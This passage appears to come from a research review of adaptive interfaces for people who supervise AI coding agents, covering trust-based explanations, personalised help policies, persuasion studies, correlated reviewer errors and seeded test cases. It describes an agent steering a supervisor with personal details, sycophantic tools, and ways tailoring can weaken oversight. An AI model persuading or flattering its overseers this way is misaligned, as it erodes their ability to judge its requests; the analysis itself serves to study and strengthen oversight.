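4. They rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

The AI was simulated, so the researchers could control how often it was right. In most of the tests it was right in 71% of cases, and a version that overstated its confidence was right in 64%.

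The researchers looked at cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

In the adaptive version, people with low trust saw a short explanation supporting the AI's answer. People with high trust saw a counter-explanation, which gave a reason the answer might be wrong. The table shows the changes in results as ranges because the researchers tested three combinations of task and AI. Inappropriate reliance is the rate of accepting wrong advice plus the rate of rejecting correct advice.

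| Type of help | Trust rating that triggered it | Inappropriate reliance | Accuracy of final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting explanation | 4 or lower | 9–38% lower | 10–19% higher |
| Counter-explanation | 9 or 10 | 19–36% lower | 8–20% higher |

These gains apply only to decisions made when trust was low or high and the person and the AI initially disagreed, so the improvement across all decisions was smaller. A test with a real language model, Llama 3.1, gave similar results. Accuracy on those decisions rose from 58.4% to 67.8%.

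Explaining every answer was less effective, and supporting explanations in every case made the doctors less accurate, so the benefit didn't come simply from having more explanations. But no group saw the same number of explanations at moments unrelated to their trust, so explanations may work better just because they are rare. People who see one in every case may stop reading them.

A simpler change, making people wait ten seconds before they could accept the AI's advice, also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. Showing people with low trust a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not help. The message was also untrue, because the AI was doing no extra reasoning, so it would be a poor choice for supervisors even if it had worked.

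Each condition had only 30 laypeople or 20 doctors. One distrustful person can account for many of the low-trust moments, so a few people may have strongly influenced the results. The trends were similar when the researchers averaged each person's results first, but in that analysis most conditions had fewer than ten people with enough relevant cases.

This method would be hard to use with Ruth because it requires knowing how much she trusts the software. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways to estimate trust from the record of each session, such as the AI's accuracy over the last five cases. The best estimates had a correlation of about 0.5 with people's ratings. None was good at detecting low or high trust. The best scores were about what a detector would get if it found half of the low-trust moments and half of its flags were wrong. The alternative is to keep asking people how much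 they trust the software, but a supervisor who already answers 200 requests a day would probably stop thinking about the question.

Participants also learned the right answer after every case, which supervisors rarely do. If Ruth approves a malicious package and nothing visibly breaks, she will probably trust the agent more. Trust also fluctuates, so help that adapts to it may not address a blind spot. Ruth could rate her trust at a moderate 6 all day, see no extra explanations and still approve every package.

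### Hiding advice from people who follow it too readily

Swaroop and colleagues adapted help to a person's tendency to follow wrong advice, which lasts longer than momentary trust. They had already shown that two test puzzles could identify over-reliant people, and they used the same test in an experiment with 526 people. Participants had 20 minutes to prescribe medicines to as many sick aliens as possible, and each alien was a logic puzzle. After about six minutes, the software had used the two test puzzles to classify each person and could then switch to a tailored policy.

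Under that policy, over-reliant people saw the AI's advice only when the AI was certain. Everyone else saw advice on every puzzle, because the researchers expected them to check it. The table compares this policy with three others by how many percentage points people's accuracy was above or below the AI's.

| Policy | Over-reliant people | Other people | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored to the person | +3 | +5 | +4 |
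| Tailored to the opposite group | −3 | +8 | +3 |
| Advice always shown first | −3 | +9 | +4 |
| Random mixture of help | −10 | +9 | 0 |

Over-reliant people did significantly better with the policy meant for them than with any other. Neither the other group nor participants as a whole showed significant differences between policies. Showing everyone the advice first would have produced about the same average accuracy, but a wider gap between the two groups.

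The gain for over-reliant people also depended on an unrealistic condition in this experiment, that the AI was "uncertain" exactly when its advice was wrong. The policy therefore hid every wrong recommendation from the people most likely to accept it. If Ruth's tool could identify malicious packages that well, it could simply block them.

A real tool would have to guess, and bad guesses could make tailoring harmful. Suppose a person accepts all the advice they see and is right 60% of the time without it. The AI makes 100 recommendations, 20 of them wrong. The table shows how many mistakes the person would make.

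| Recommendations hidden | Mistakes where the AI was wrong | Mistakes where the AI was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| All 20 wrong ones | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 10 of the wrong ones and 20 of the right ones | 14 | 8 | 22 |

In the last row, the tool finds half of the wrong recommendations but also hides a quarter of the right ones, leaving the person slightly worse off than with no tailoring.

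Tailoring also seems to have made some people less careful. Among people who did not over-rely on advice in the test puzzles, those with the tailored policy later accepted 41% of wrong recommendations, compared with 18% of those who got a random mixture of help. In the group's previous experiment, everyone got the random mixture for ten minutes before tailoring began, and careful participants then accepted 22% of wrong recommendations under every policy. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that the mixture taught people to check the advice, and that early tailoring began before they had learned to. They found this by exploring the data afterwards, so it needs a proper test. If they are right, tailored help can change a person's habits enough that the tool's earlier classification of them is no longer accurate.

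These careful participants rated the policy meant for over-reliant people most helpful. It hid the wrong advice, so they could safely accept what they saw, and they worked about 20% faster than with the policy meant for them. This is good as long as the filter works, but it gives people a reason to stop checking, and their high ratings would encourage a company to keep the policy.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), an earlier study by the same group, found that a person's over-reliance stayed stable within a session. That doesn't show that it would stay stable for a month, especially if the help changes.

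### Choosing the kind of help

To correct a blind spot, a tool has to track errors by type of problem. The system that comes closest to this is Modiste, which Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, designed to minimise each person's errors. It starts with no information about the person. For each new question, the more successful of its two versions works like this:

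1. It finds earlier questions that resemble the new one.
2. It calculates how often the person got those questions wrong with each kind of help.
3. It chooses the kind with the lowest error rate, but gives a bonus to kinds it has rarely tried.
4. It records whether the person answered correctly.

Suppose Ruth has judged 20 malicious packages that her company planted as tests. She missed six of the ten she saw without help, but only two of the ten that came with details about the publisher. Modiste would start showing her those details. Dan might miss one in ten either way, so the details wouldn't help him.

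The researchers tested Modiste with 80 people on two tasks. In the first, 30 people identified animals in 100 images each. The options were to show a model's answer, a summary of other people's answers, or no help. On the last ten images, people using the more successful version of Modiste made significantly fewer errors than any comparison group, including one whose help followed a policy learned from other people.

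However, each group had only five people. The researchers had also degraded some images so that the model was reliable for certain animals and the summary was reliable for others. The right help therefore depended mostly on the animal. This makes the result better evidence that the system can learn which help works than that different people need different help.

In the second task, 50 people answered 60 questions each on mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy. Modiste could show a language model's answer or hide it. People did better with Modiste than with no help, but no better than people who always saw the model's answer. Most participants did better with the model's answers. Modiste did learn to hide them from some people who were good at mathematics, the model's weak subject. The researchers used an old model, text-davinci-003, and today's models are much better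 at mathematics, so there would be even less reason to hide their answers.

Modiste also needs immediate feedback on whether each answer was correct. With ten seeded test cases a day, Ruth's tool would need six working days to collect the 60 graded answers that each participant gave in under an hour. If two of the ten were packages, only twelve of the 60 answers would be about packages, and those would be divided among the different kinds of help. The tool could detect from twelve answers that she misses most packages, but could hardly determine which kind of help is best.

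Srinivasan and Thomason raise the more basic objection that Modiste assumes people will keep responding to each kind of help in the same way. Some careful participants began to accept wrong advice, which suggests that this assumption can fail. A tool could give more weight to recent answers, but it would then have even fewer answers to learn from.

### Better answers now or better skills later?

A system that minimises errors has no reason to teach. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made learning part of the goal. Their system scored each piece of help like this:

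score = (1 − λ) × correct now + λ × correct later without help

Each "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The designers choose a value of λ from 0 (only the current answer matters) to 1 (only learning matters).

Suppose Ruth's tool can either tell her whether a package is malicious or show her the publisher's details and let her decide. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Type of help | Correct now | Correct later without help | Score if λ = 0 | Score if λ = 0.5 |
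|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the answer | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Shows the publisher's details | 70% | 60% | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The tool gives Ruth the answer when λ is below one third and shows her the details when λ is higher. It has the same information about her in both cases, so whether she gets any practice depends on a number the designers chose.

In the experiments, people chose exercise plans for fictional clients. They received either no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a recommendation if they asked for one. The researchers first collected answers from 142 people who got these options more or less at random. Software then used those records to work out the best option for each of 64 situations, defined by factors such as the topic, the person's knowledge and how much they enjoy demanding thought.

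Two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, then tested the policies. In both, policies designed for accuracy led to more correct answers than always showing a recommendation with an explanation. In the first, people who enjoy demanding thought got 75% of answers right with the accuracy policy, compared with 71% for the AI alone and 59% for people working alone. But the system had information that a real tool would lack about which cases the AI got wrong, and the accuracy policy tended to offer no help in those cases.

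Learning was harder to improve. In the first experiment, people with the learning policy did no better on the final unaided questions than people who had always seen a recommendation with an explanation. The learning policy beat the accuracy policy only among people who get less enjoyment from demanding thought, and there was no significant difference in the second experiment. Buçinca and colleagues attribute these results to a weak signal and the lack of any kind of help that reliably teaches. The final test in the first experiment had only six questions, so it gave very little information about what each person had learned.

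For people who get less enjoyment from demanding thought, the learning policy relied mostly on explanations without recommendations, the kind of help that seemed to teach best. Yet people followed wrong advice more often with that kind of help than with any other. Ruth may therefore make more mistakes while using a tool designed to help her learn, which is safe only if something else checks the packages. Letting her ask for help when she wants it may not solve the problem, because people who get less enjoyment from demanding thought rarely asked.

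None of these projects followed people beyond a single session. They show that tailored help can improve decisions while it is available, but not that it removes the weakness. The return of the gauges in the 1996 cockpit experiment is still better evidence that a benefit can outlast the intervention, at least briefly.

### Tailored arguments can change minds without better advice

Knowing about a person also makes it easier to persuade them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with an AI and then rank them again. The companies were real but unnamed, and participants saw financial data and arguments for and against each one. The researchers chose companies that could reasonably be ranked in any order, and participants' first rankings included all six possible orders.

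The AI, which used GPT-5.4, argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in rotation, regardless of what the participant thought. They instructed the model to present the ranking as its own judgement. For half of the participants, it also had to connect every argument to details of their life, such as their job, age, household or income. Separately, half of the participants got a conversational style matched to their personality. The AI had the same evidence and presented its case in the same order for every participant.

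Fitting the arguments to people's circumstances had a large effect. Of the 120 people who got such arguments, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the other 120. The first group's odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking were about twice as high (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38 times). Matching the arguments' style to people's personalities had no reliable effect on the rankings.

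Despite this influence, fitted arguments made no detectable difference to how people rated the AI's trustworthiness, intelligence, likeability or correctness, or the quality of its responses. Participants did report feeling more influenced, so asking directly about influence might reveal an effect that a satisfaction survey would miss. People whose first ranking was further from the AI's judged its advice less correct but moved more towards its ranking, though they also had further to move. An exploratory analysis suggested that people with less investment expertise were easier to influence.

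The task had no right answer, so the experiment measured influence, not error. Some people may have made a better choice after thinking about their own circumstances, since age and income matter to an investor. But the AI's ranking came from a rotation, so its quality can't explain why people moved towards it.

An agent could influence a supervisor in the same way. Suppose it asks Ruth to approve a package and mentions that she has a release on Friday and that her team lost a week to delays last month. Both facts may be true and may matter to her, but they have nothing to do with whether the package is safe.

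Other evidence on personalised persuasion is mixed. Rahman and colleagues describe studies in which political messages written for a person's profile were no more persuasive than general ones. But in short online debates, an AI with basic personal details about its opponents changed their views more often than human debaters did. Larger studies found that a model's training, its instructions and the relevant facts it presented mattered more than personalisation. The stock experiment is therefore a good reason to test oversight tools for this effect, though we can't use it to predict the effect's size with much confidence.

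Tailoring can also please people without changing what they do. Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Ruijten in which people had a higher opinion of a system that matched their personality but were no more persuaded by it. A dominant style was more persuasive, but people liked it less. A tool rewarded for good ratings might therefore learn to be pleasant without improving people's decisions.

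The tool might also learn to agree with its user, because people accept advice more readily when it fits what they already believe. *Adjust for Trust* lists sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, among the causes of inappropriate reliance. Ruth already thinks most packages are safe, so a sycophantic tool would tell her she is right. The stock experiment did not test this, because the AI had to defend its assigned ranking even when the participant disagreed.

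### What separates correction from steering?

The systems that reduced errors and the one that moved people towards an arbitrary ranking all tailored what each person saw. They differed in their goals and in whether anyone knew the right answer.

| Work | Goal | Who had the right answer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Adjust for Trust* | Less over-reliance and under-reliance | The participant, after each case | Fewer errors when trust was low or high |
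| Swaroop and colleagues | Accurate answers, then speed | The system, before each case | Gains for over-reliant people, but not overall |
| Bhatt and colleagues | Fewest errors for each person | The system and the participant, after each case | Better than every fixed kind of help on one task of two |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Accuracy or learning | The system, before each case | Better accuracy, but little improvement in learning |
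| Rahman and colleagues | Arguing for an assigned ranking | Nobody, because there was none | Movement towards an arbitrary ranking |

The same help can correct a person's errors or only persuade them. A supporting explanation for someone with low trust is an attempt to persuade them. In the trust experiments it counted as correction because the researchers also measured how often people accepted wrong answers, and wrong rejections fell by more than any increase in wrong acceptances.

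Suppose a company used the same method in a coding tool but measured only how many requests supervisors approved. The explanations for distrustful supervisors would raise approvals, so the company would keep them. The counter-explanations for trusting supervisors would lower approvals, so the company would probably remove them. The remaining explanations would persuade reluctant supervisors to approve requests, while Ruth, who already approves every package, would never see a reason to doubt one.

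## Does tailoring make oversight uneven?

Tailoring can widen or narrow the gap between supervisors, and giving everyone the same help can still leave a wide one. In the earlier example about suspicious packages, Anna checks 80% of the packages that the tool flags and Ben checks 10% when neither supervisor gets alerts. The table shows how that example's ordinary and stronger alerts change the gap.

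| Who gets an alert | Anna checks | Ben checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both get the ordinary alert | 90% | 20% | 70 points |
| Only Anna gets the ordinary alert | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| Only Ben gets the stronger alert | 80% | 70% | 10 points |

Alerts change the gap between supervisors only when they help some more than others, and they can then widen the gap or nearly close it. We therefore can't tell whether oversight is even by checking whether everyone has the same screen.

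No published study seems to have measured how much oversight quality varied between supervisors before and after a tool adapted to each of them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most work on the subject is conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. In the closest result, from Swaroop and colleagues' alien puzzles, over-reliant people were 2 points less accurate than the others under the tailored policy, compared with 12 points when everyone saw the AI's advice first. This is encouraging, but it compares the averages of two groups, and the AI in that experiment was "uncertain" exactly when it was wrong.

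A proper study would have to test people before the tailoring began. In the trip-planning tasks of *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), average scores on cases with misleading AI advice ranged from 0.21 to 0.72 across six conditions. Scores had varied in much the same way before people saw the advice, and the advice lowered the overall average only from 0.473 to 0.457. The range alone therefore doesn't show that the advice did far more harm in some conditions than in others.

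### How differently do people respond to the same help?

The best evidence on individual differences comes from a study of radiologists who all used the same AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without the AI's estimate of the probability of each disease. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates did not make them more accurate on average. The estimates improved accuracy when radiologists were unsure and reduced it when they were already confident that a disease was absent.

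An average effect of zero can include gains for some people and losses for others. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for such differences in data on 140 radiologists from the same experiment. The radiologists rated the probability of 15 findings on a scale from 0 to 100. With the AI, one radiologist's average error fell by 1.4 points and another's rose by 1.3. Some of that range must be chance, because most of them read only 30 patients' X-rays in each condition, with and without the AI. After a statistical correction for chance, the half who benefited most improved by about 0.5 points and the other half got worse by about 0.4.

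These effects are small compared with the existing differences between radiologists. Without AI, their average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points, and those with smaller errors generally still did better with AI.

Yu and colleagues could not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging, familiarity with AI tools and skill were all poor predictors. When the researchers measured skill and benefit on separate cases, they found no statistically significant relationship between the two. Using the same cases for both had made the weakest radiologists seem to gain most, because someone who has an unlucky run on those cases without AI will look weak, then seem to improve with it.

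Other studies do find that the same AI narrows the gap between less and more experienced readers. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, the share of cancers found rose from 55.4% to 64.1% for senior residents and from 56.9% to 61.6% for junior residents. Consultants rose from 68.5% to 70.5%, which could be chance. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, a review, reports the same general pattern for broken bones. But *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of studies on lung nodules, warns against concluding that juniors gain more, because only one study gave a separate result for senior readers and studies defined "junior" differently.

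Results outside medicine are mixed too. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) reports that AI help increased the standard deviation of novices' performance by about 47%. In a field experiment at Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that an AI assistant narrowed the gap in service quality between customer service agents, but partly because the best agents got worse.

None of these tools adapted to the individual. Their results show how much variation a tailored tool would have to deal with, and that its designers can't expect to close the gap simply by giving junior staff more help. Tailoring could widen the gap in three main ways: the model may fit some people badly, it may have better data on some than on others, and it may give people fewer warnings about things they have neglected in the past.

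### When the model fits some people badly

A tool that adapts to workload first has to estimate it, and a wrong estimate brings help at the wrong time. *A Systematic Review of Ground-Truth Labeling and Prediction* (Das, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) examined 75 studies that used machine learning to estimate workload, often from signals such as brain activity, heart rate and eye movements. The models averaged 85.6% accuracy on people whose data they had trained on and 80.3% on new people.

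The first average comes from 44 studies and the second from 13 others, with different tasks and sensors, so the difference of about five points is not a measured drop. Comparisons within a single study are more informative. In one study by McKendrick and colleagues, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect fell from about 0.91 to about 0.81 when the model judged new people. Only seven of the 75 studies tested a system that adapted to people while they worked.

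An average for new people also doesn't show how unevenly the errors are spread among them. In *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking*, Sale, Stolar and colleagues (2026) used a webcam to film 72 people doing four tasks at once, at three levels of difficulty. A model identified the difficulty level from face and head movements 85% of the time when it had trained on the same people, but only 43% of the time for a new person, compared with 33% for guessing. The 85% may be too high, because the one-minute clips overlapped and some footage could have been in both the training and test data.

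The researchers then trained a separate model for each person, as a tailored tool would. With 11 clips at each level, average accuracy reached 73%, but individual accuracy ranged from 23% to 98%. Although everyone had supplied the same amount of data, some people's models were still worse than guessing.

*Synheart Capacity* (2026) shows how such errors could affect an interface. Its model estimated stress and effort from wearable sensors. In tests on 21 people whose data had not been used in training, average accuracy per person ranged from 45% to 98%, where guessing would get 50%. For two of them, the estimates of stress and effort were close to the maximum whatever they were doing. An interface relying on those estimates would give these two people help all the time, and perhaps withhold all but the most urgent warnings. For two others, the estimates went down as the work got harder, so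 the interface would withdraw help when they needed it.

Models of people's decisions can be just as uneven. Wu and colleagues' permission system, for example, was far more accurate for some users than for others.

Training a model on more data from the people it fits badly can make it work better for them. *Towards Field-Deployable Wearable IMU Systems for Occupational Activity Recognition* (2026) tested a system that recognises what workers are doing from motion sensors. It worked poorly for a few people, so the researchers added some of their data to its training. Average accuracy for the four worst cases rose from 68.4% to 85.2%. A company could do the same for supervisors, but only if it looked at each person's results and not just the average.

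### When the tool knows some people better

A tool can assess someone more accurately if they have a long record. Suppose Anna and a new colleague both miss 30% of malicious packages. Anna has seen 100 seeded packages, so the tool's estimate of her miss rate will almost certainly be between 20% and 40%. Her colleague has seen only ten, so the estimate could easily be from 10% to 50%. If the estimate is 10%, the tool will give her colleague no extra help.

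Experienced people may also supply cleaner data, for example because they answer similar requests more consistently. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. It would fit the pattern among Wu and colleagues' worst-predicted users, though nobody tested whether experience explained that pattern.

Designers could give each new supervisor settings learned from colleagues, which will suit people who resemble those colleagues. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that personalised systems create more work for people who differ from the majority, because they must keep correcting the system's assumptions. A new supervisor with an unusual background might have to make these corrections when they know least about the job.

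A long record can be a disadvantage, though. If the tool accommodates supervisors' habits, it has already used Ben's long record to suppress his warnings, while the newcomer still gets every warning because the tool doesn't yet have enough evidence to suppress any.

### When past neglect decides what people see

Clinicians' response rates had ranged from 0% to 92% in the New York shingles pilot, and those who had ignored the reminder most were the most likely to stop receiving it. The published totals can't show whether the gap between clinicians widened.

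A tool can even create a gap between supervisors who started out the same. For example, two supervisors might each catch 60% of problems with an alert and 20% without one. If the tool stops alerting anyone who responds to four or fewer of their first ten alerts, the cutoff used earlier, there is about a 28% chance that exactly one of them loses the alerts through bad luck. That supervisor will then catch 20% of problems while the other still catches 60%, and each one's record will seem to justify how the tool treats them.

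### What if two people review every case?

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of problems. After tailoring, one misses 5% and the other 55%. If they share the work equally, the average is still 30%, so a manager who watches only the average will see no change. But a problem's chance of getting through is now 5% or 55%, depending on which reviewer gets it.

Now suppose both people must review every case, and one person missing a problem doesn't make the other any more likely to miss it. Before tailoring, 0.30 × 0.30 = 9% of problems get past both reviewers, and afterwards 0.05 × 0.55 = 2.75% do. The uneven pair is better because the careful reviewer now checks every case. Even if the other reviewer missed every problem the careful one missed, only 5% would get past both.

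This advantage reverses if tailoring gives both people the same blind spot. Suppose half of all problems are dangerous deletions and half are malicious packages, and Ruth and Dan each start out missing 30% of each kind.

| | Ruth misses | Dan misses | Both miss, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tailoring | 30% of deletions, 30% of packages | 30% of deletions, 30% of packages | 9% |
| Opposite blind spots | 5% of deletions, 55% of packages | 55% of deletions, 5% of packages | 2.75% |
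| Same blind spot | 5% of deletions, 55% of packages | 5% of deletions, 55% of packages | 15.25% |

In every row, each person misses 30% of problems overall. When two people share a blind spot, together they let through 0.25% of the deletions but 30.25% of the packages, an average of 15.25%. Two reviews are still better than one, but much worse than they were before tailoring.

Ruth and Dan have opposite blind spots because they had different experiences, but colleagues often have the same training and use the same tool. The differences between tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* also suggest that some problems are hard for nearly everyone. People in that study sometimes misread even the results of their own tests.

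Help from the same AI can also make reviewers' judgments more alike. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, AI assistance raised a measure of agreement among five clinicians from 0.49 to 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. Patients benefit if the result depends less on who reads their scan. But if the AI misses a fracture and two clinicians reading the same scan both trust it, the second reading adds little.

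People also tend to overestimate how independent two checks are. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists treated the AI's estimate as separate evidence, even though it came from the same X-ray they were reading. A company that uses a language model as its second reviewer could make a similar mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models improve.

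Even a modest overlap in what reviewers miss can matter. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.25 between the errors of pairs of models that judged the same claims. If two reviewers each missed 30% of problems and their misses had that correlation, about 14% of problems would get past both of them, compared with 9% if their misses were independent.

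### Who should get which cases?

If Ruth and Dan have opposite blind spots, a company could send deletions to Ruth and packages to Dan. With one reviewer per case, they would miss 5% of problems, compared with 30% if the company assigned cases at random. If both reviewed everything, they would miss 2.75%, but the work would double. If they share a blind spot, it makes no difference which of them gets the packages, and the company needs a third person or a software check without that weakness.

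Sending each case to the stronger reviewer also has drawbacks. Ruth would get no practice with packages, so she would be a poor substitute when Dan was on holiday. And if one reviewer is better at everything, sending them every case could overload them until they no longer catch 95% of problems.

A company with several strong and several weak reviewers should pair each strong reviewer with a weak one. Suppose strong reviewers miss 5% of problems, weak ones miss 55%, and their misses are independent. Two strong reviewers would both miss 0.25% of problems, and two weak ones would both miss 30.25%. With mixed pairs, the rate would be 2.75% for every case.

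Another option doesn't require a model of each supervisor. In the method that *Beyond AI advice* (2026) recommends, a person and an AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Compared with showing people the AI's advice, this raised accuracy by 8 percentage points for the weakest third of decision-makers, 3.2 for the middle third and 1.9 for the strongest. The weakest gained most because the method corrected more of their decisions, which doesn't mean they got better at the job.

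### Is it fair to the people affected?

Customers whose data is at stake can't choose whether Ruth or Ben reviews the agent's work. If the company assigns cases at random, every customer at least starts with the same risk. But if the reviewer who misses 55% of problems always works nights or covers the same region, the same customers bear the extra risk every time.

Supervisors differ even without tailored interfaces, so some unevenness is unavoidable. A company is more responsible for a gap between supervisors when its own tool creates or widens it, especially if the company never checked for one. But a change that widens the gap can still be worth making. If tailoring cut two supervisors' miss rates from 30% each to 5% and 25%, all customers would be safer. The weakest supervisor's miss rate is usually a better guide to fairness than the size of the gap.

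Unequal help can also be unfair to supervisors. Ben's stronger alert takes him twice as long as an ordinary one. If his bonus depends on how many requests he handles, he will lose money because the tool is correcting his weakness, and he will have a good reason to ask for the alert's removal.

### Who gets the blame for a miss?

If the tool stops warning Ruth about packages and she then approves a malicious one, her name will be on the approval. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it. Ruth could still stop the installation, but without the tool's warnings she would be less likely to notice that she should.

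Research on how jurors judge radiologists suggests that an AI's warnings can increase the blame radiologists face for missing something. In an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. According to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a summary by AZmed, which sells radiology AI, 72.9% held the radiologist liable for the missed bleed when the AI had flagged it, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too.

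Learning about the AI's errors made people more forgiving of the radiologist. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, the share of participants who sided with the patient fell from half to a third after they learned how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study in which the way people work with the AI also mattered.

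These experiments did not include a case in which the system detected a problem but hid the warning. In such a case, the records might show that the software had flagged the package and that Ruth had approved it, but not that the flag never reached her screen. People who saw only those records might blame her for ignoring a warning she never received.

The company could argue that Ruth is to blame for this because she dismissed so many earlier warnings. That argument would be stronger if the company had told her that dismissals would remove future warnings and had given her a way to restore them. Without that information and option, she was only answering the prompts in front of her, and the company decided what the tool would learn from her answers.

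The same problem affects ordinary performance reviews. If Dan's screen highlights malicious packages and Ruth's hides them, his better score is partly due to the better screen. A manager who used those scores to decide promotions would be rewarding Dan for help that Ruth didn't get.

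## How can an organisation tell whether tailoring is hiding problems?

A supervisor's record depends partly on what their screen showed them, so an organisation also needs evidence that doesn't depend on how supervisors react. Seeded test cases can supply some of it.

### Fictional bombs in real luggage

Airports have tested baggage screeners with seeded cases for decades. *One year later* (Schwaninger and Wales) traces the idea to proposals for radar monitors and industrial inspectors that were already common by 1964. In the United States, a 1990 law directed the Federal Aviation Administration to improve the human side of screening. *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000* (Cormier and Fobes, 1996) describes trials planned for San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila to find out whether planted images would keep screeners alert and measure each screener's performance.

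The technique is called threat image projection. For cabin bags, it works like this:

1. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. It does this to about 1–4% of bags.
2. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button.
3. A message appears at once, stating whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without it. If not, staff search the bag.
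4. The system records whether the screener caught the fictional threat.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with their results on covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of the covert items. Each standard deviation increase in a screener's projection score was associated with about 46% higher odds of passing a covert test. The scores therefore reflect real skill, but they overstate it, because screeners caught a larger share of the fictional items than of the real ones.

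Some fictional items are too easy to recognise. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners examine 600 projected images. About one in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. They estimate that without the badly aligned items, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. This distortion is small, but planted commands for a coding agent could be much easier to recognise if someone writes them in a hurry.

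### Do planted threats make people better at finding real ones?

The airport data can't show whether planted threats improve detection, because every screener in the study got the projected images. Laboratory experiments suggest that planted threats do improve detection, but only of threats of the same kind as those planted.

People often miss things that rarely appear. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 29 publications and found that people were much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, though their ability to distinguish targets from other things did not measurably change. Planting extra targets might counteract that reluctance by making targets seem more common.

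Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Students searched for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, only one in ten of which contained a T. Detection in these displays improved when the researchers scattered 50 extra displays with a T among them and told students afterwards whether they had caught each added T.

In a second experiment, 160 people looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was the same letter, people got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested why. People looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen planted most often, but they didn't inspect more of the display. If a company planted only dangerous deletions, Ruth might get even better at spotting deletions and still approve every malicious package.

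Planted targets can also make people too suspicious. False alarms stayed rare in Becker and colleagues' experiments, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), which simulated cancer screening, found in one experiment that they almost tripled, to about 20%. People found more targets without getting better at telling them from harmless images. A supervisor who blocked a fifth of all harmless packages would soon frustrate everyone waiting for them. Companies therefore need to plant some suspicious-looking but harmless cases too, and count how many each supervisor blocks.

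Caruso and colleagues found that people were more reluctant to report rare targets when they got feedback after every trial, probably because most of it confirmed that nothing was there. So it may be better to give Ruth feedback on planted cases than to congratulate her each time she approves something harmless.

### What does it cost to test every supervisor?

Suppose a supervisor catches 21 of 30 seeded packages, or 70%. The usual approximation for the 95% margin of error is:

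margin = 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of cases)

For 30 cases, this gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so the supervisor's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 86%. The table shows what it would take to test 20 supervisors on five kinds of problem.

| Seeded cases per supervisor, for each kind | Margin of error at 70% | Total cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 points | 1,000 |
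| 30 | 16 points | 3,000 |
| 120 | 8 points | 12,000 |

If each case takes a minute, 3,000 cases take 50 hours of the team's time. The company would only have to write 150 of them, since every supervisor could get the same set, provided that colleagues don't warn each other. At ten a day, each supervisor would need 15 working days to finish, and an adaptive tool could change the screen several times in that time.

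Even then, 30 cases are too few to detect most changes. If Ruth caught 70% before the tool adapted to her and 50% afterwards, the difference could be due to chance.

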